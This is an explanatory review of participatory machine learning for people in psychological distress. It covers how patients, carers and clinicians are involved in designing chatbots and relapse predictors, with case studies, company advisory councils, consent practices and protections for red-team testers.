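# Participatory machine learning for people in psychological distress: involving patients, carers and clinicians in design

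## What participatory machine learning is and why distress changes it

Participatory machine learning means building a machine learning system with the people it affects taking part in the decisions. In mental health, those people are patients, their carers (the relatives, partners and friends who support them) and clinicians (the psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, therapists and doctors who treat them). The systems range from chatbots that offer support to programs that estimate how likely a patient is to relapse.

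Designing a support chatbot, for example, involves many decisions. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology* (2026), a systematic review, describes chatbots as the most used AI tool in psychological intervention, with uses ranging from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on negative patterns of thought, to suicide prevention. Someone has to decide whether the chatbot will teach coping exercises, keep lonely people company or steer users towards human help. Someone also has to choose its data, because a machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, and text from self-help forums will teach it different habits from therapy transcripts.

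Labels are the human judgements attached to examples, such as a rating of how well a reply handles a mention of self-harm, and they depend heavily on who does the judging. The training goal determines what kind of reply the model learns to give. Developers commonly favour replies that people prefer, though the reply a user enjoys may not be the one that helps. For testing, someone chooses the conversations in which the chatbot must do well and defines what counts as failure. Release requires decisions about who may use the chatbot, who monitors it, and what would make its owners withdraw it. People can participate at any of these stages, and a project may involve patients in one but not the others.

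### From Scandinavian factories to machine learning

The idea goes back to at least the early 1970s, when Norwegian computer professionals worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give workers more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces (Kuhn and Winograd, *Participatory Design*, 1996). Kristen Nygaard, a co-developer of the programming language SIMULA, helped the union create a national agreement that specified unions' rights to take part in decisions on new workplace technology. The design foundation Bauhaus Dessau dates a Swedish successor, DEMOS, to 1975–79 and a Danish one, DUE, to 1977–80. The best-known project, UTOPIA, began in 1981 at the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions, according to Sjögren and Sundblad's *Co-operative Design*. Pelle Ehn, who took part in this work, describes in *Scandinavian Design* a "strong commitment to the idea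 of industrial democracy". Unlike most patients, these workers had an organisation that could bargain for them and an agreement that gave it rights.

The approach reached hospitals first through their staff. The Florence project of Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig, which ran parallel to UTOPIA, involved nurses in the design of hospital computer systems. Patients became involved later through co-design, in which designers and affected people work out a design together, ideally across the whole process. In *Scoping Review of Co-Design in Mental Health Research*, Roennfeldt, Stewart and colleagues (2025) attribute the spread of co-design in health to policies that demanded more patient involvement and to a growing respect for lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of mental illness or distress, or of using services for it. Carers have first-hand experience of caring for someone, which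 is different, so involving them does not substitute for involving patients. Roennfeldt and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found that "co-design", "co-production" and "patient and public involvement" were used loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

Machine learning researchers took up the tradition more recently. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning for the label "Participatory AI". The tradition was awkward to apply to machine learning. A print worker could handle a mock-up of a new page-layout machine and see how it would change the job, but few people, developers included, can look at a language model's internal settings and predict its replies. Millions of people also contribute to such a model without knowing it, because something they once wrote ended up in its training text, and calling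 them participants would make the word meaningless.

### Four levels, two reasons

Because "participation" covers so much, researchers grade it by how much participants decide. Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) has eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own, where "own" means that participants lead.

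| Level | What participants do | Example from a chatbot project |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give feedback on request | Patients rate greetings that the developers wrote |
| Involve | Discuss options that others have set, and influence the choice | Patients and nurses debate which of several planned crisis replies is best |
| Collaborate | Create the options together with the developers | Patients, clinicians and engineers write the crisis replies together |
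| Lead | Make the decisions, including those about the process | A patient organisation decides whether to build a chatbot at all, and on what terms |

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research uses a similar scale: consultation, collaboration, co-production and user control. *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research* (2026) applied it to 21 papers on childhood communication difficulties and placed 14 of them at consultation, the lowest level, so the tendency to stop there is not unique to AI.

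People who argue for participation give two reasons. The first is that participants know things developers do not, so involving them should make a tool safer, more effective or better suited to its users. The second is that people affected by a technology have a right to share in decisions about it, regardless of the effect on the product. A trial that found no benefit from co-design would weaken the first argument but not the second. Respecting this right also requires more involvement, since a survey may be enough to improve a screen but does not give respondents a share in the decisions that follow.

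Delgado and colleagues add that "better" is ambiguous, since it can mean closer to users' values or more profitable for the designers. Roennfeldt and colleagues found both reasons in mental health research, along with a third, that funders require involvement. Australia's main medical research funder asks applicants to show that they have engaged consumers and communities.

### How far AI projects let people decide

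Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, including participatory design and deliberative democracy, to develop four questions to ask of any project: why it involves participants, what they can influence, who takes part, and in what form. Each answer can range from consulting participants to letting them lead. What participants can influence often matters most, because patients can have full control over a trivial decision, such as the colour of a chatbot's buttons.

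They then applied the questions to 80 research papers from computing conferences that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model, for instance the information it uses or the threshold at which it raises a flag, and only 8 let them shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, 57 did so only once. Delgado and colleagues concluded that most participatory AI projects only consult participants.

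None of the 80 projects allowed participants to rule AI out. This is partly a selection effect, because a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have been published as an AI project.

Interviews with 12 researchers who wrote the papers suggest why. Company researchers had to fit participation around performance targets, and academics around publication deadlines and short funding. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, and defended this as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that participation can be worse than none when it extracts people's labour or when a token exercise replaces a serious one. Their objection is stronger in mental health, because describing a suicide attempt to a design team that has already fixed its plans can burden a person in a way that testing a shopping app does not.

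Shortage of time also encourages what Delgado and colleagues call proxies for participation, in which someone or something else stands in for the affected people. One health counselling project, for example, used actors trained to play patients. Sometimes specialists in user research carry messages between participants and engineers, who may never meet. A project can also train a model on people's stated preferences and consult it in their place. The model can become outdated if those preferences change. One interviewee, who was building a system to allocate resources, watched participants change their priorities during the exercise meant to record them.

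Clinicians are sometimes participants and sometimes proxies for patients. A nurse speaks from her own experience when she explains how an alert would disrupt a ward round, but she is a proxy when she says what patients would want from it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of contributions to AI systems and would require projects to make such roles explicit, so that nobody mistakes an intermediary's input for direct involvement.

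Later counts follow different rules, so none gives a clean before-and-after comparison. The largest, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), collected 131 projects from public documents. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 of them, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. The 85 is a much larger share than the 8 in 80 that opened up scope and purpose in the 2023 count. Most of the gap probably comes from selection, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and warns against reading the collection as a census. In both counts, few projects involved participants in work on the model itself.

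Kim and colleagues coded 37 projects on Delgado's scale and placed 9 at consult, 16 at involve, 11 at collaborate and 10 at lead, with some projects at more than one level. They had looked for variety, so the figures show that some projects reach the higher levels but are weak evidence of how many do. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) identifies 37 clinical AI studies that involved clinical staff, 8 of which used the language of co-design or participatory design. Several of the others used only interviews or usability tests. Six used clinicians' knowledge to identify variables for training the model, which goes beyond consulting them about the interface.

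Participatory design outside AI seems to keep people involved for longer. Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024), in *Participatory design*, found participation at several stages of the process in 65 of 88 articles, whereas 18 of the 80 AI projects in the 2023 analysis involved the same participants more than once. These measures differ, but not enough to explain such a wide gap. Digital health also leans towards consultation. Bernaerts, Van Daele and colleagues (2024), in *User involvement in digital mental health*, report that the most common approach is user-centred design, in which users advise on an idea designers have already formed.

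### What distress changes

A person's capacity to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice can rise and fall within weeks or even hours. Someone who joins an advisory group in a good month may be in hospital by its second meeting, and people in a crisis, who know most about it, are the least able to attend a workshop. *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress* (2026) allowed for this by having young people advise on its questions and materials during and after their own hospital stay, and letting them join or leave advisory meetings as they wished. The drawback of this flexibility is that whoever is well enough to turn up has the most influence. People who describe a crisis after it has passed are also, to a degree, speaking on behalf of their earlier selves.

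Patients depend on the services that invite them to take part in design. A patient whose psychiatrist asks what she thinks of the clinic's new relapse predictor may reasonably wonder whether a frank answer will affect her care. She may also doubt that anyone will believe her. The 17 service users interviewed for *Turning to Service Users* (2026) described losing value and credibility as people when they became service users, and felt that others reduced them to their symptoms. In such a setting, staff can mistake an objection to a design for a sign of illness, a difficulty the metalworkers did not have.

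Stigma also discourages participation in a more practical way. Chatbots appeal to people who fear judgement partly because they offer anonymity, but in a design workshop those people have to show their faces. A project can easily end up consulting the people who mind exposure least and building for those who mind it more. Writing about psychosis in *Collaboration and co-design between research experts and experts with lived experience*, Just, Van der Eycken and colleagues (2026) write that stigmatisation and discrimination in health services deter people from treatment, particularly when developers have built it without them. They hold digital tools to an especially high standard because of the added risk that someone will misuse sensitive data.

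Worry about data often stems from a fear of coercion. Within living memory, institutions have detained people for mental illness without legal process and treated them against their will. A program that detects a coming relapse could bring help sooner, but it could also lead to an unwanted admission. The UK's Mental Health Foundation indefinitely halted one of its own apps after service user advisers warned that data might reach companies and government agencies, including criminal justice agencies. A developer who had never faced detention might well have treated the same data flow as an administrative matter.

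A single reply can also harm someone in distress. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to one in a thousand disclosures of suicidal thoughts. It would give about a hundred dangerous replies in 100,000 such conversations, but a group of patients who read fifty sample conversations would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one. Participants can describe what makes a reply dangerous, and may recognise a dangerous reply that engineers would accept. Establishing that such replies are rare enough requires testing on a much larger scale than reading samples allows.

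People in psychological distress are usually called "vulnerable", a disputed term. Bernaerts and colleagues apply it to children, older adults and people with mental health conditions, and argue that vulnerability is a reason for more participation, with co-design as the more sensible approach for such groups. But a review board or a cautious team can use the same word to justify keeping patients out for their own protection and asking clinicians instead. The word also places the weakness in the person, when much of what this section has described lies in their surroundings: a clinic that controls their treatment, a record that others may read, staff who discount what they say. A project team can take precautions against these circumstances without assuming that the people it invites are fragile. Patients in design workshops have objected to the language of "risk" as well.

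## Who takes part, how much they decide and how they are protected

Those precautions begin with the choice of whom to invite, because a tool for people in distress affects several groups with different knowledge and sometimes different wishes. Patients know which sentences they could still take in during a crisis and which would have made them close the app. But no single patient can speak for all of them. Muchamore, Karanikolas and Gooding (2024), in *How Lived Experience Expertise Shapes Research and Development in Digital Mental Health*, reviewed 50 studies for the research funder Wellcome and interviewed 11 experts with lived experience. They found that some people welcome technology that monitors their lives because it helps them and their clinicians understand what is happening, while others find it intrusive. A team that invites only one patient may mistake that person's view for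 the view of patients in general.

Carers often notice a change in sleep or speech before the patient does, and they are there on nights and weekends when the clinic is closed. They cannot say what an episode feels like, and their interests can conflict with the patient's, most obviously over alerts. A mother whose son has attempted suicide may want a chatbot to warn her at the slightest sign of risk, but he may stop confiding in it if it does.

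Meta and OpenAI have handled this conflict differently. Since July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has alerted parents who supervise a teenager's account when the teenager's chats with its assistant suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Parents and experts helped decide which conversations warrant an alert, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), and Meta tells the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets adult users choose whether to name one person to be contacted, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). That person may receive a brief notice after a human reviewer has looked at the case, but never sees the conversation. The users' ages explain much of the difference. Even so, Meta lists parents, who receive the alerts, among those who helped set the threshold. It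 does not list teenagers, although it consults youth advisers more generally.

Peer workers are people with lived experience employed by a mental health service to support its patients. They can often explain patients' and clinicians' views to each other, but a project may criticise the practices of the clinic that pays them, and someone years into recovery may be in a very different situation from a patient in a first psychotic episode. Clinicians see far more cases than any patient or carer. They know which advice could be dangerous, what the law requires and how many alerts a ward can handle, but they know little about people who never come to the clinic. They are inclined towards more alerts because they have to answer for a missed suicide, and towards fewer because they have to follow up every false alarm.

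### Recruiting, paying and preparing people

O'Donnell, Ardill‐Young and colleagues (2026), in *‘That Essence of Empowerment’*, give an unusually full account of how to run a group that includes both patients and staff of a mental health service. Their project in Sydney was about food insecurity among people with severe mental illness, not AI, but a project on a relapse predictor might also have to bring patients and staff together. Between March 2023 and February 2024, 9 patients, 11 health professionals and 4 researchers took part in two six-hour workshops and seven 90-minute focus groups.

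Case managers gave patients a sheet on which to express interest. Fifteen patients did so, 9 took part and 5 came to every session. Fifteen professionals also expressed interest, 11 took part and 3 came to every session, so patients attended more reliably in this small group. Recruiting through case managers reaches people who would not answer an advertisement. It also lets staff decide who hears about the project, and a case manager may pass over a patient who complains a lot.

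App developers often recruit participants from their existing users. Muchamore and colleagues criticise this because it misses people who do not seek digital help or cannot get it. Entry requirements can also exclude people. The Sydney team required a diagnosis of severe mental illness, but relaxed this for the pilot of its food programme after focus groups showed whom it might exclude.

One team paid participants by bank transfer for their time and travel, and provided food. Payment is partly a matter of fairness, since a nurse who attends during working hours earns a salary for that time and a patient does not. In some countries a fee can reduce a person's welfare benefits, so a team should ask participants before paying them. If a team pays only those who stay to the end, participants lose money by leaving a session that has become upsetting.

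Preparation in Sydney began with a meeting where a researcher went through the consent form with each person. One peer worker thought this contact mattered a great deal because people arrived knowing what to expect. During the sessions, facilitators introduced each technical term with a local example, then asked the group to define it. The group defined "model of care", for example, as "the way a health service is delivered".

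A team building a relapse predictor could use example numbers to discuss its alarm threshold with patients, carers and clinicians. If 10 of 100 patients will relapse this month, one setting might flag 8 of those 10, along with 20 people who would have stayed well. A stricter setting might flag 5 of the 10 and only 6 others. A group that has worked through such numbers can debate which setting is better without knowing how the model reaches its estimates.

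### Running the sessions and keeping a record

Small arrangements in the Sydney project affected who spoke. When facilitators left participants to work at their tables, a clinician usually took the notes, and one of the project's leaders felt power shift at that moment. The team responded by rotating the note-taking, offering private notebooks, and having people rate proposals anonymously. It also paired a psychologist with a facilitator who had lived experience. Facilitators met participants at a familiar place near the clinic and walked with them to the university, where some would not have gone alone.

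Timing the six-hour workshops was harder because some patients took evening medication that left them groggy the next morning, and one described an energy crash at three in the afternoon. After participants asked for smaller discussions, the team replaced the workshops with focus groups of one to four people.

The researchers did not record the workshops because they feared a recorder would put people off. Two of them took notes instead, without marking whether a patient or a professional was speaking. This protected the speakers but makes it difficult to check whether the professionals' ideas survived more often than the patients'. A project that wants to check this could log each proposal, the speaker's group but not their name, the decision, who made it and why.

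After every session, participants received a written summary, which a researcher then discussed with each of them individually. One patient told the team that the summaries showed the researchers had listened. Participants had no comparable opportunity to correct the final analysis. They could comment on it only in conversation, when the researchers reported the results.

### What the Sydney team found about power

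Patients gave 13 responses to surveys after the two workshops, and in all of them they said they were very likely to join another co-design project. In several, they also described feeling heard and having more confidence in their own minds.

Two patients, however, described being ignored or talked down to. One, who had needed food vouchers for the family, heard a professional remark that she always budgeted for her own children. The patient felt insulted and considered not coming back. After telling the facilitators during a break, the patient accepted psychological support and returned for later sessions.

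O'Donnell and colleagues conclude that power imbalances are inescapable but manageable. This conclusion calls for some caution because the researchers were evaluating their own project, and not everyone who attended the workshops went on to the focus groups. The phrase in their title also came from a peer worker describing how patients felt. The researchers counted their two peer workers among the 11 professionals, so this was a staff member speaking for patients, however well placed to do so.

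Two of the project's leaders, one a researcher with lived experience, later reviewed the whole process using a published framework that separates five kinds of power. They asked who had unearned advantages, who chose the participants, who set the goal, who assigned the roles and who made the rules for working together. They found problems that the surveys had missed. Everyone on the research team spoke English as a first language, which may have kept some people from taking part. Participants saw the academics as authorities, partly because the workshops took place at a university. The topic, food insecurity, was set before any patient in the workshops had spoken, though the group did define the problem together.

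The team formed a steering committee only after the second workshop, when it realised that patients and staff needed more say in how the project ran. One patient, one peer worker and one dietitian joined the researchers on the committee. They reviewed the ethics application and the focus group questions, and opened new ways to share the results. Other participants did not help design or analyse the study, which the leaders attributed to a lack of money, confidence and support.

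### Who can overrule whom

Participants' influence depends on what happens when they disagree with the developers, whatever the project calls its method. The four common arrangements differ more in how disagreements are settled than in the number of meetings.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | What participants can do if they lose the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Single workshop | The project team | Very little, since the group no longer exists |
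| Standing advisory group | The project team or company | Object again, ask for reasons, resign, go to the press |
| Co-researchers on the team | The whole team, or its head if it cannot agree | Reopen the question at the next meeting, refuse to put their names to the result |
| Leadership by people with lived experience | The leaders, within limits set by funders and the law | The question reverses: engineers and clinicians have to persuade them |

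These arrangements only loosely match the four levels from consult to lead. An advisory group may meet for years and only comment on drafts, but an organisation can also choose to treat advice as binding, as the Mental Health Foundation in effect did when it halted its own app.

The proportion of researchers with lived experience also matters. In Sydney, a researcher with lived experience helped to win the funding and co-led every stage. O'Donnell and colleagues still rate their own team at the "bare minimum" for co-design, because most of its researchers were conventional ones and the standard they used calls for at least half to have lived experience.

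A project in a forensic psychiatric centre in Ghent, Belgium, illustrates how much depends on who speaks first. Such centres treat people with severe mental disorders who have committed violent offences, and give patients little control over daily life. Ren, Proesmans and colleagues wanted to develop a companion robot that would monitor stress and help patients calm themselves (*Designing Robots with, not for*, 2025).

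The researchers first showed therapists a teddy bear containing a pressure sensor and a microphone, and asked about ethical concerns and risks. The therapists rejected it. At a second workshop, patients proposed other shapes, including cushions, abstract forms and animals. They also wanted the robot to tell them how stressed they were and to reward them for calming down. Functions and emotional responses were settled at a third workshop, and at a fourth the patients worked on how the robot should react to touch. They designed and made its skin themselves, and the resulting robot took the form of an alpaca.

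The therapists' veto may have spared patients a toy that some would have found childish or distressing. It also meant that therapists filtered the idea before any patient saw it, which Sydney's mixed tables avoided. Patients had wide freedom over the robot's form and some over its behaviour. The researchers chose its purpose, and they also wanted to track how patients interacted with it over the long term. Ren and colleagues warn that the robot must not feel like surveillance, but they do not specify who may see its records. They also do not give the number of patients or measure any effect on stress, so the workshops are evidence that detained patients can design such a device, but not that it helps them.

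Ren and colleagues concede that the alpaca may look much like an ordinary teddy bear. They argue that its value lies in the patients having made it, citing the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to prize what they have helped to build. This gives reason to expect benefits for the patients who helped make the alpaca, but not for later patients who simply receive one.

### Expert councils at AI companies

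Companies whose chatbots reach people in distress have mostly chosen standing advisory groups and filled them with professionals. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) presents the council's members as researchers and experts with decades of work on how technology affects emotions and mental health. No member sits on the council as a patient or carer. OpenAI promises the members regular meetings and states that it remains responsible for its decisions. According to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), the technology site Ars Technica found it striking that none of the eight members specialises in suicide prevention, given that a court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

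OpenAI has taken its experts' advice on some matters. It consulted individual council members on which parental controls to build first and on how to alert parents that a teenager may be in distress, and it credits them with the alerts' caring tone. But when testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (latest version October 2026) explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert. OpenAI describes no role for the council in checking that the alerts work.

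Advice also failed to change OpenAI's plans. In October 2025, hours after the company introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" in which ChatGPT would hold erotic conversations with adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* both relay Wall Street Journal reporting that the council discussed the plan in January 2026 and unanimously opposed it. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age check. One member, recalling users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would proceed.

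OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely by late March, and in September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council was not solely responsible for this reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes objections from staff, advisers and investors. It suggests that investors may have been decisive, because they saw a small return for a large risk to the company's reputation. Engineers had also struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. OpenAI did promise long-term research on emotional attachment, one of the council's worries, before making any decision.

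Meta's council, which dates from April 2026, has a wider range of expertise. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) lists the members of the company's existing groups of suicide and self-harm advisers, youth advisers and body image experts, along with new members who work on responsible AI. The council's role is still to give input. Separately, Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review its assistant's replies to teenagers about suicide and self-harm, and says it is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

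Meta has previously acted on warnings about Instagram only temporarily. Its own panel of 18 experts advised that beauty filters could harm teenage girls, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged at a trial in California that the company had disabled the filters only briefly (Fortune, 2026). Instagram's well-being team had wanted to keep a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery while it gathered more data on harm to girls, according to 2019 emails that lawyers showed the court (The Star, *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial*, 2026).

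How these examples became public limits what they can show. Companies announced the advice they followed, which mostly concerned tone, wording and priorities. The press and a lawsuit revealed the advice they did not follow, which concerned whether to offer a feature at all. Comparing the two would be much easier if companies published their councils' advice together with their replies.

### Consent, distress and the right to leave

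Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe meaningful participation as a ladder of three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, the ability to shape the outcome. Each rung requires the ones below it. A patient who does not understand what a model will do with her words has not consented, even if she has signed a consent form. If she understands and agrees but cannot change anything, she has consented but has no agency.

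In a clinic, the bottom two rungs need repeated attention because patients' capacity fluctuates. The Sydney project therefore repeated its consent procedure for every session. Each time, patients' clinical teams judged whether they could consent, and patients had at least 24 hours to decide. The clinical team knows the patient best but is not neutral if the clinic wants the tool. In that case, someone independent of both the clinic and the project would be a better judge.

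Asking again for consent does not help when a participant has lost the capacity to give it. Participants can prepare for this while they are well by writing down whom the team should call, what usually helps them, and whether the team may keep using what they have already contributed. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires researchers to ask an unpaid carer what a person who cannot consent would have wanted before including that person in research. Researchers must also withdraw anyone included this way who shows any wish to stop. These rules apply to research, but a company may not regard a design workshop with patients as research, and then no ethics committee will review its plans.

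Ajmani and colleagues require consent to be free of coercive forces, which is hard to achieve in a locked ward. A detained patient may suspect that joining will look like progress and that refusing will look like non-compliance. Not telling the people who decide on leave or discharge which patients refused would remove some of this pressure. Ren and colleagues describe no consent procedure for the Ghent workshops, though they say that ethical considerations limited the number of patients.

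There is less disagreement about distress plans. Participants need to know beforehand that a session may upset them, and someone other than the person leading it should be free to sit with anyone who leaves. In Sydney, several participants used this support while the others carried on working. A plan should also cover the next day, when a participant may be alone and still upset by the session.

Withdrawing is harder in machine learning than in other design work. A participant can leave a workshop, and a team can delete an interview. But once a model has been trained on a patient's ratings or messages, removing their influence usually means training it again without them, and few teams will do that for one person. Consent forms should give the date after which contributions can no longer be withdrawn. They should also separate permission to take part in discussions from permission to train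 on what people say there, so that a patient can agree to the discussions but refuse the training.

### Support for people who test and label disturbing conversations

Some participants work outside workshops. Testers play a user in crisis to see how a chatbot replies, and annotators read and label conversations, sometimes for days on end. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. It cites testers' reports of guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. David Mohr, a co-author, also sits on OpenAI's council.

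Content moderators, who review posts that others have written, report many of the same problems. Pendse and colleagues argue that testers face an additional risk because they help create the material. For example, to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda, a tester has to write like a racist. Knowing that they are not interacting with a real person may not protect testers much. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress, and even those who saw only the learner's text were more stressed than at baseline.

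The evidence does not show how common lasting harm is. Much of it consists of interviews, press accounts and comparisons with other work, and testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. But there are other reasons for protection. Many moderators are not formal employees and may have no health benefits, and confidentiality agreements can prevent both moderators and testers from talking about what they saw. Pendse and colleagues say employers have a duty to protect workers, as with any other workplace hazard. They look for safeguards in the similarly demanding work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Actors, for instance, have routines for stepping out of a role, and therapists discuss hard cases with a supervisor.

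People who test a support chatbot usually play someone who is suicidal or frightened, and a tester with lived experience may be replaying part of her own life. That may make her tests more realistic, but also more distressing for her. She should be able to choose which scenarios she plays, and to refuse one at the last minute without losing pay. Teams should give the same choice to clinicians, some of whom have lost patients to suicide.

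### The charge of tokenism

Critics say that much participation in health research is for show. O'Donnell and colleagues explain that this happens even without bad faith, when funders require involvement and researchers who doubt its worth or do not know how to do it invite a few patients as a formality. The patients may come away feeling used.

Evidence from digital mental health partly supports the critics. Muchamore and colleagues began with 707 papers whose titles or abstracts suggested some input from people with lived experience, but only 50 of them, about 7 per cent, described those people's views in depth. The rest appear mostly to have measured whether users accepted an existing product. AI researchers call some practices "participation-washing", and Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found several projects trying to correct participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

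Taking part can be worthwhile whatever becomes of the product. The Sydney project is good evidence for this. Patients gained confidence, and some came to understand their own difficulties better. Professionals went on to train colleagues about food insecurity and set up a working group without the researchers. But a company could use the same argument to defend a workshop whose results it discarded. People can benefit from feeling heard even when nobody acts on what they say, and a survey at the end of the day will mostly measure whether they felt heard.

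Participation can be modest without being tokenistic if the team is open about its limits. Muchamore and colleagues recommend that every project make clear who decides what, and by that standard a single workshop on the wording of crisis messages can be honest. Participation becomes tokenistic when the team implies that people have more influence than it will allow, or consults them after making the decision. OpenAI did not overstate its council's influence, since it told members from the start that the company would decide. But it consulted them too late on adult mode, because by the January meeting they were objecting to a plan that the company had already told them it would carry out.

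## Deciding what to build and whether to build it

By the time a team has a prototype to show, it has usually decided what problem the tool will address, what the tool will output, and what error rate is acceptable. Patients, carers and clinicians who join before then can influence these decisions, provided someone turns their views into instructions engineers can use.

### From a remark to a specification

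Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, interviewed 58 people with psychosis, a condition in which people may hear voices or hold false beliefs that feel certain. One of them said of relapse, "If I know beforehand, I could make a real difference". This person needs time to act, so a designer can require the tool to warn the patient several days before a full relapse. An engineer then needs a quantity to predict, perhaps the chance of a relapse within seven days. Because some predictions will be wrong, the group also has to agree on how much error to tolerate, such as how many false warnings it would accept for each relapse caught.

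For a chatbot the team specifies a behaviour instead of a quantity. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Step | Relapse alert | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Time to act before an episode takes hold | Advice that fits the user's family and culture |
| Requirement | Warn several days ahead | Learn about the user's circumstances before advising |
| Quantity or behaviour | Chance of relapse within seven days | Ask one optional question before the first suggestion |
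| Tolerable error | 100 false alarms a week among 1,000 patients | Advice without the question in 1 conversation out of 20 |

Meaning can get lost when a team turns a problem into data. Engineers might define a relapse as a hospital admission because hospitals record admissions well. But admission depends partly on free beds and clinicians' judgement, and a patient who got through a terrible fortnight at home would count as having stayed well. Patients and carers can spot this mistake without technical training, but only if the team shows them the definition.

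Different methods suit different steps. Interviews bring out needs and the experiences behind them, such as a past detention that makes someone wary of alerts. Storyboards use a few drawn panels to show when a person would turn to a tool and what would happen next. Paper prototypes, which are rough sketches of screens, make people choose particular questions, buttons and wording. None of these methods helps much in deciding how much error is tolerable, because they don't show participants how the tool goes wrong. For that, participants need figures on a real system's mistakes, such as false alarms, or examples of them.

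### What participants changed

*Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People* (Grové, 2021) describes how Australians aged 15 to 17 shaped a school chatbot called Ash. Forty completed a questionnaire, 15 gave interviews, and a youth reference group commented on drafts. The researchers used the interviews to decide that the chatbot would teach pupils about mental health and support their wellbeing, alongside a school psychologist or wellbeing coordinator. Young people called early versions boring, so the team added animated images. They also found the character too feminine, a stereotype of a caring and sensitive woman, so the team made Ash a robot without a gender. The young people voted for its name, supplied slang, and asked for information about drugs and alcohol, sexuality and identity.

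A separate group of five psychologists advised on safety, including an alert to a trusted adult whom each user named when consenting. The system sorted worrying phrases into low, medium and high risk. Grové does not describe young people helping to set these levels, although they could have pointed out that trigger words such as "die" and "kill" would also flag harmless phrases like "dying of embarrassment". They might also have had views on the trusted adult, since some found friends or family judgmental. Interviewees needed a parent's consent, which probably kept out teenagers who were hiding their distress at home.

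In *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support*, Sangha, Partridge and Raeside (2026) present Ash as an example of co-design, which they define as shared decision-making power. Such examples are rare. In a review they cite of 41 co-design studies of mental health interventions for young people, no study reached a high degree of participation and more than half had a low one. Ash only partly meets their definition, because the young people had real influence over its character and topics but apparently little over its alerts.

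Participants can also change the data that a later model will depend on. *Co‐Designing a Social Media and Anxiety Survey* (Lawn, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes the first step towards a chatbot that detects anxiety from data phones collect in the background. The survey is meant to find out which features of social media use matter, and in what circumstances. Ten people with lived experience reviewed the draft in three two-hour online sessions. The project's academic leaders introduced themselves at the first session and then left so that the panel could speak freely.

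The panel rejected a list of diagnoses to tick, so the team decided to let respondents describe themselves instead. The panel also opposed body image questionnaires that resembled an eating disorder assessment, and asked for answer options that let people say social media was both helpful and stressful. This last change matters for the future chatbot because a model trained on forced choices cannot learn that the same app both calmed and upset someone on the same evening.

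The panel objected most strongly to the language of risk. Members compared it to wrapping people in cotton wool, and proposed "dignity of risk", the principle that people with lived experience should have equal power in deciding what is safe for them. They also objected to the word "tracked", which reminded them of coercion and, for some, of Melbourne's long pandemic lockdowns. A gentler word may make the survey less alarming, but the planned chatbot would still monitor people's phone use. The panel asked for co-design to continue when the team builds the chatbot, and the team's decisions about monitoring will be a good test of the panel's influence.

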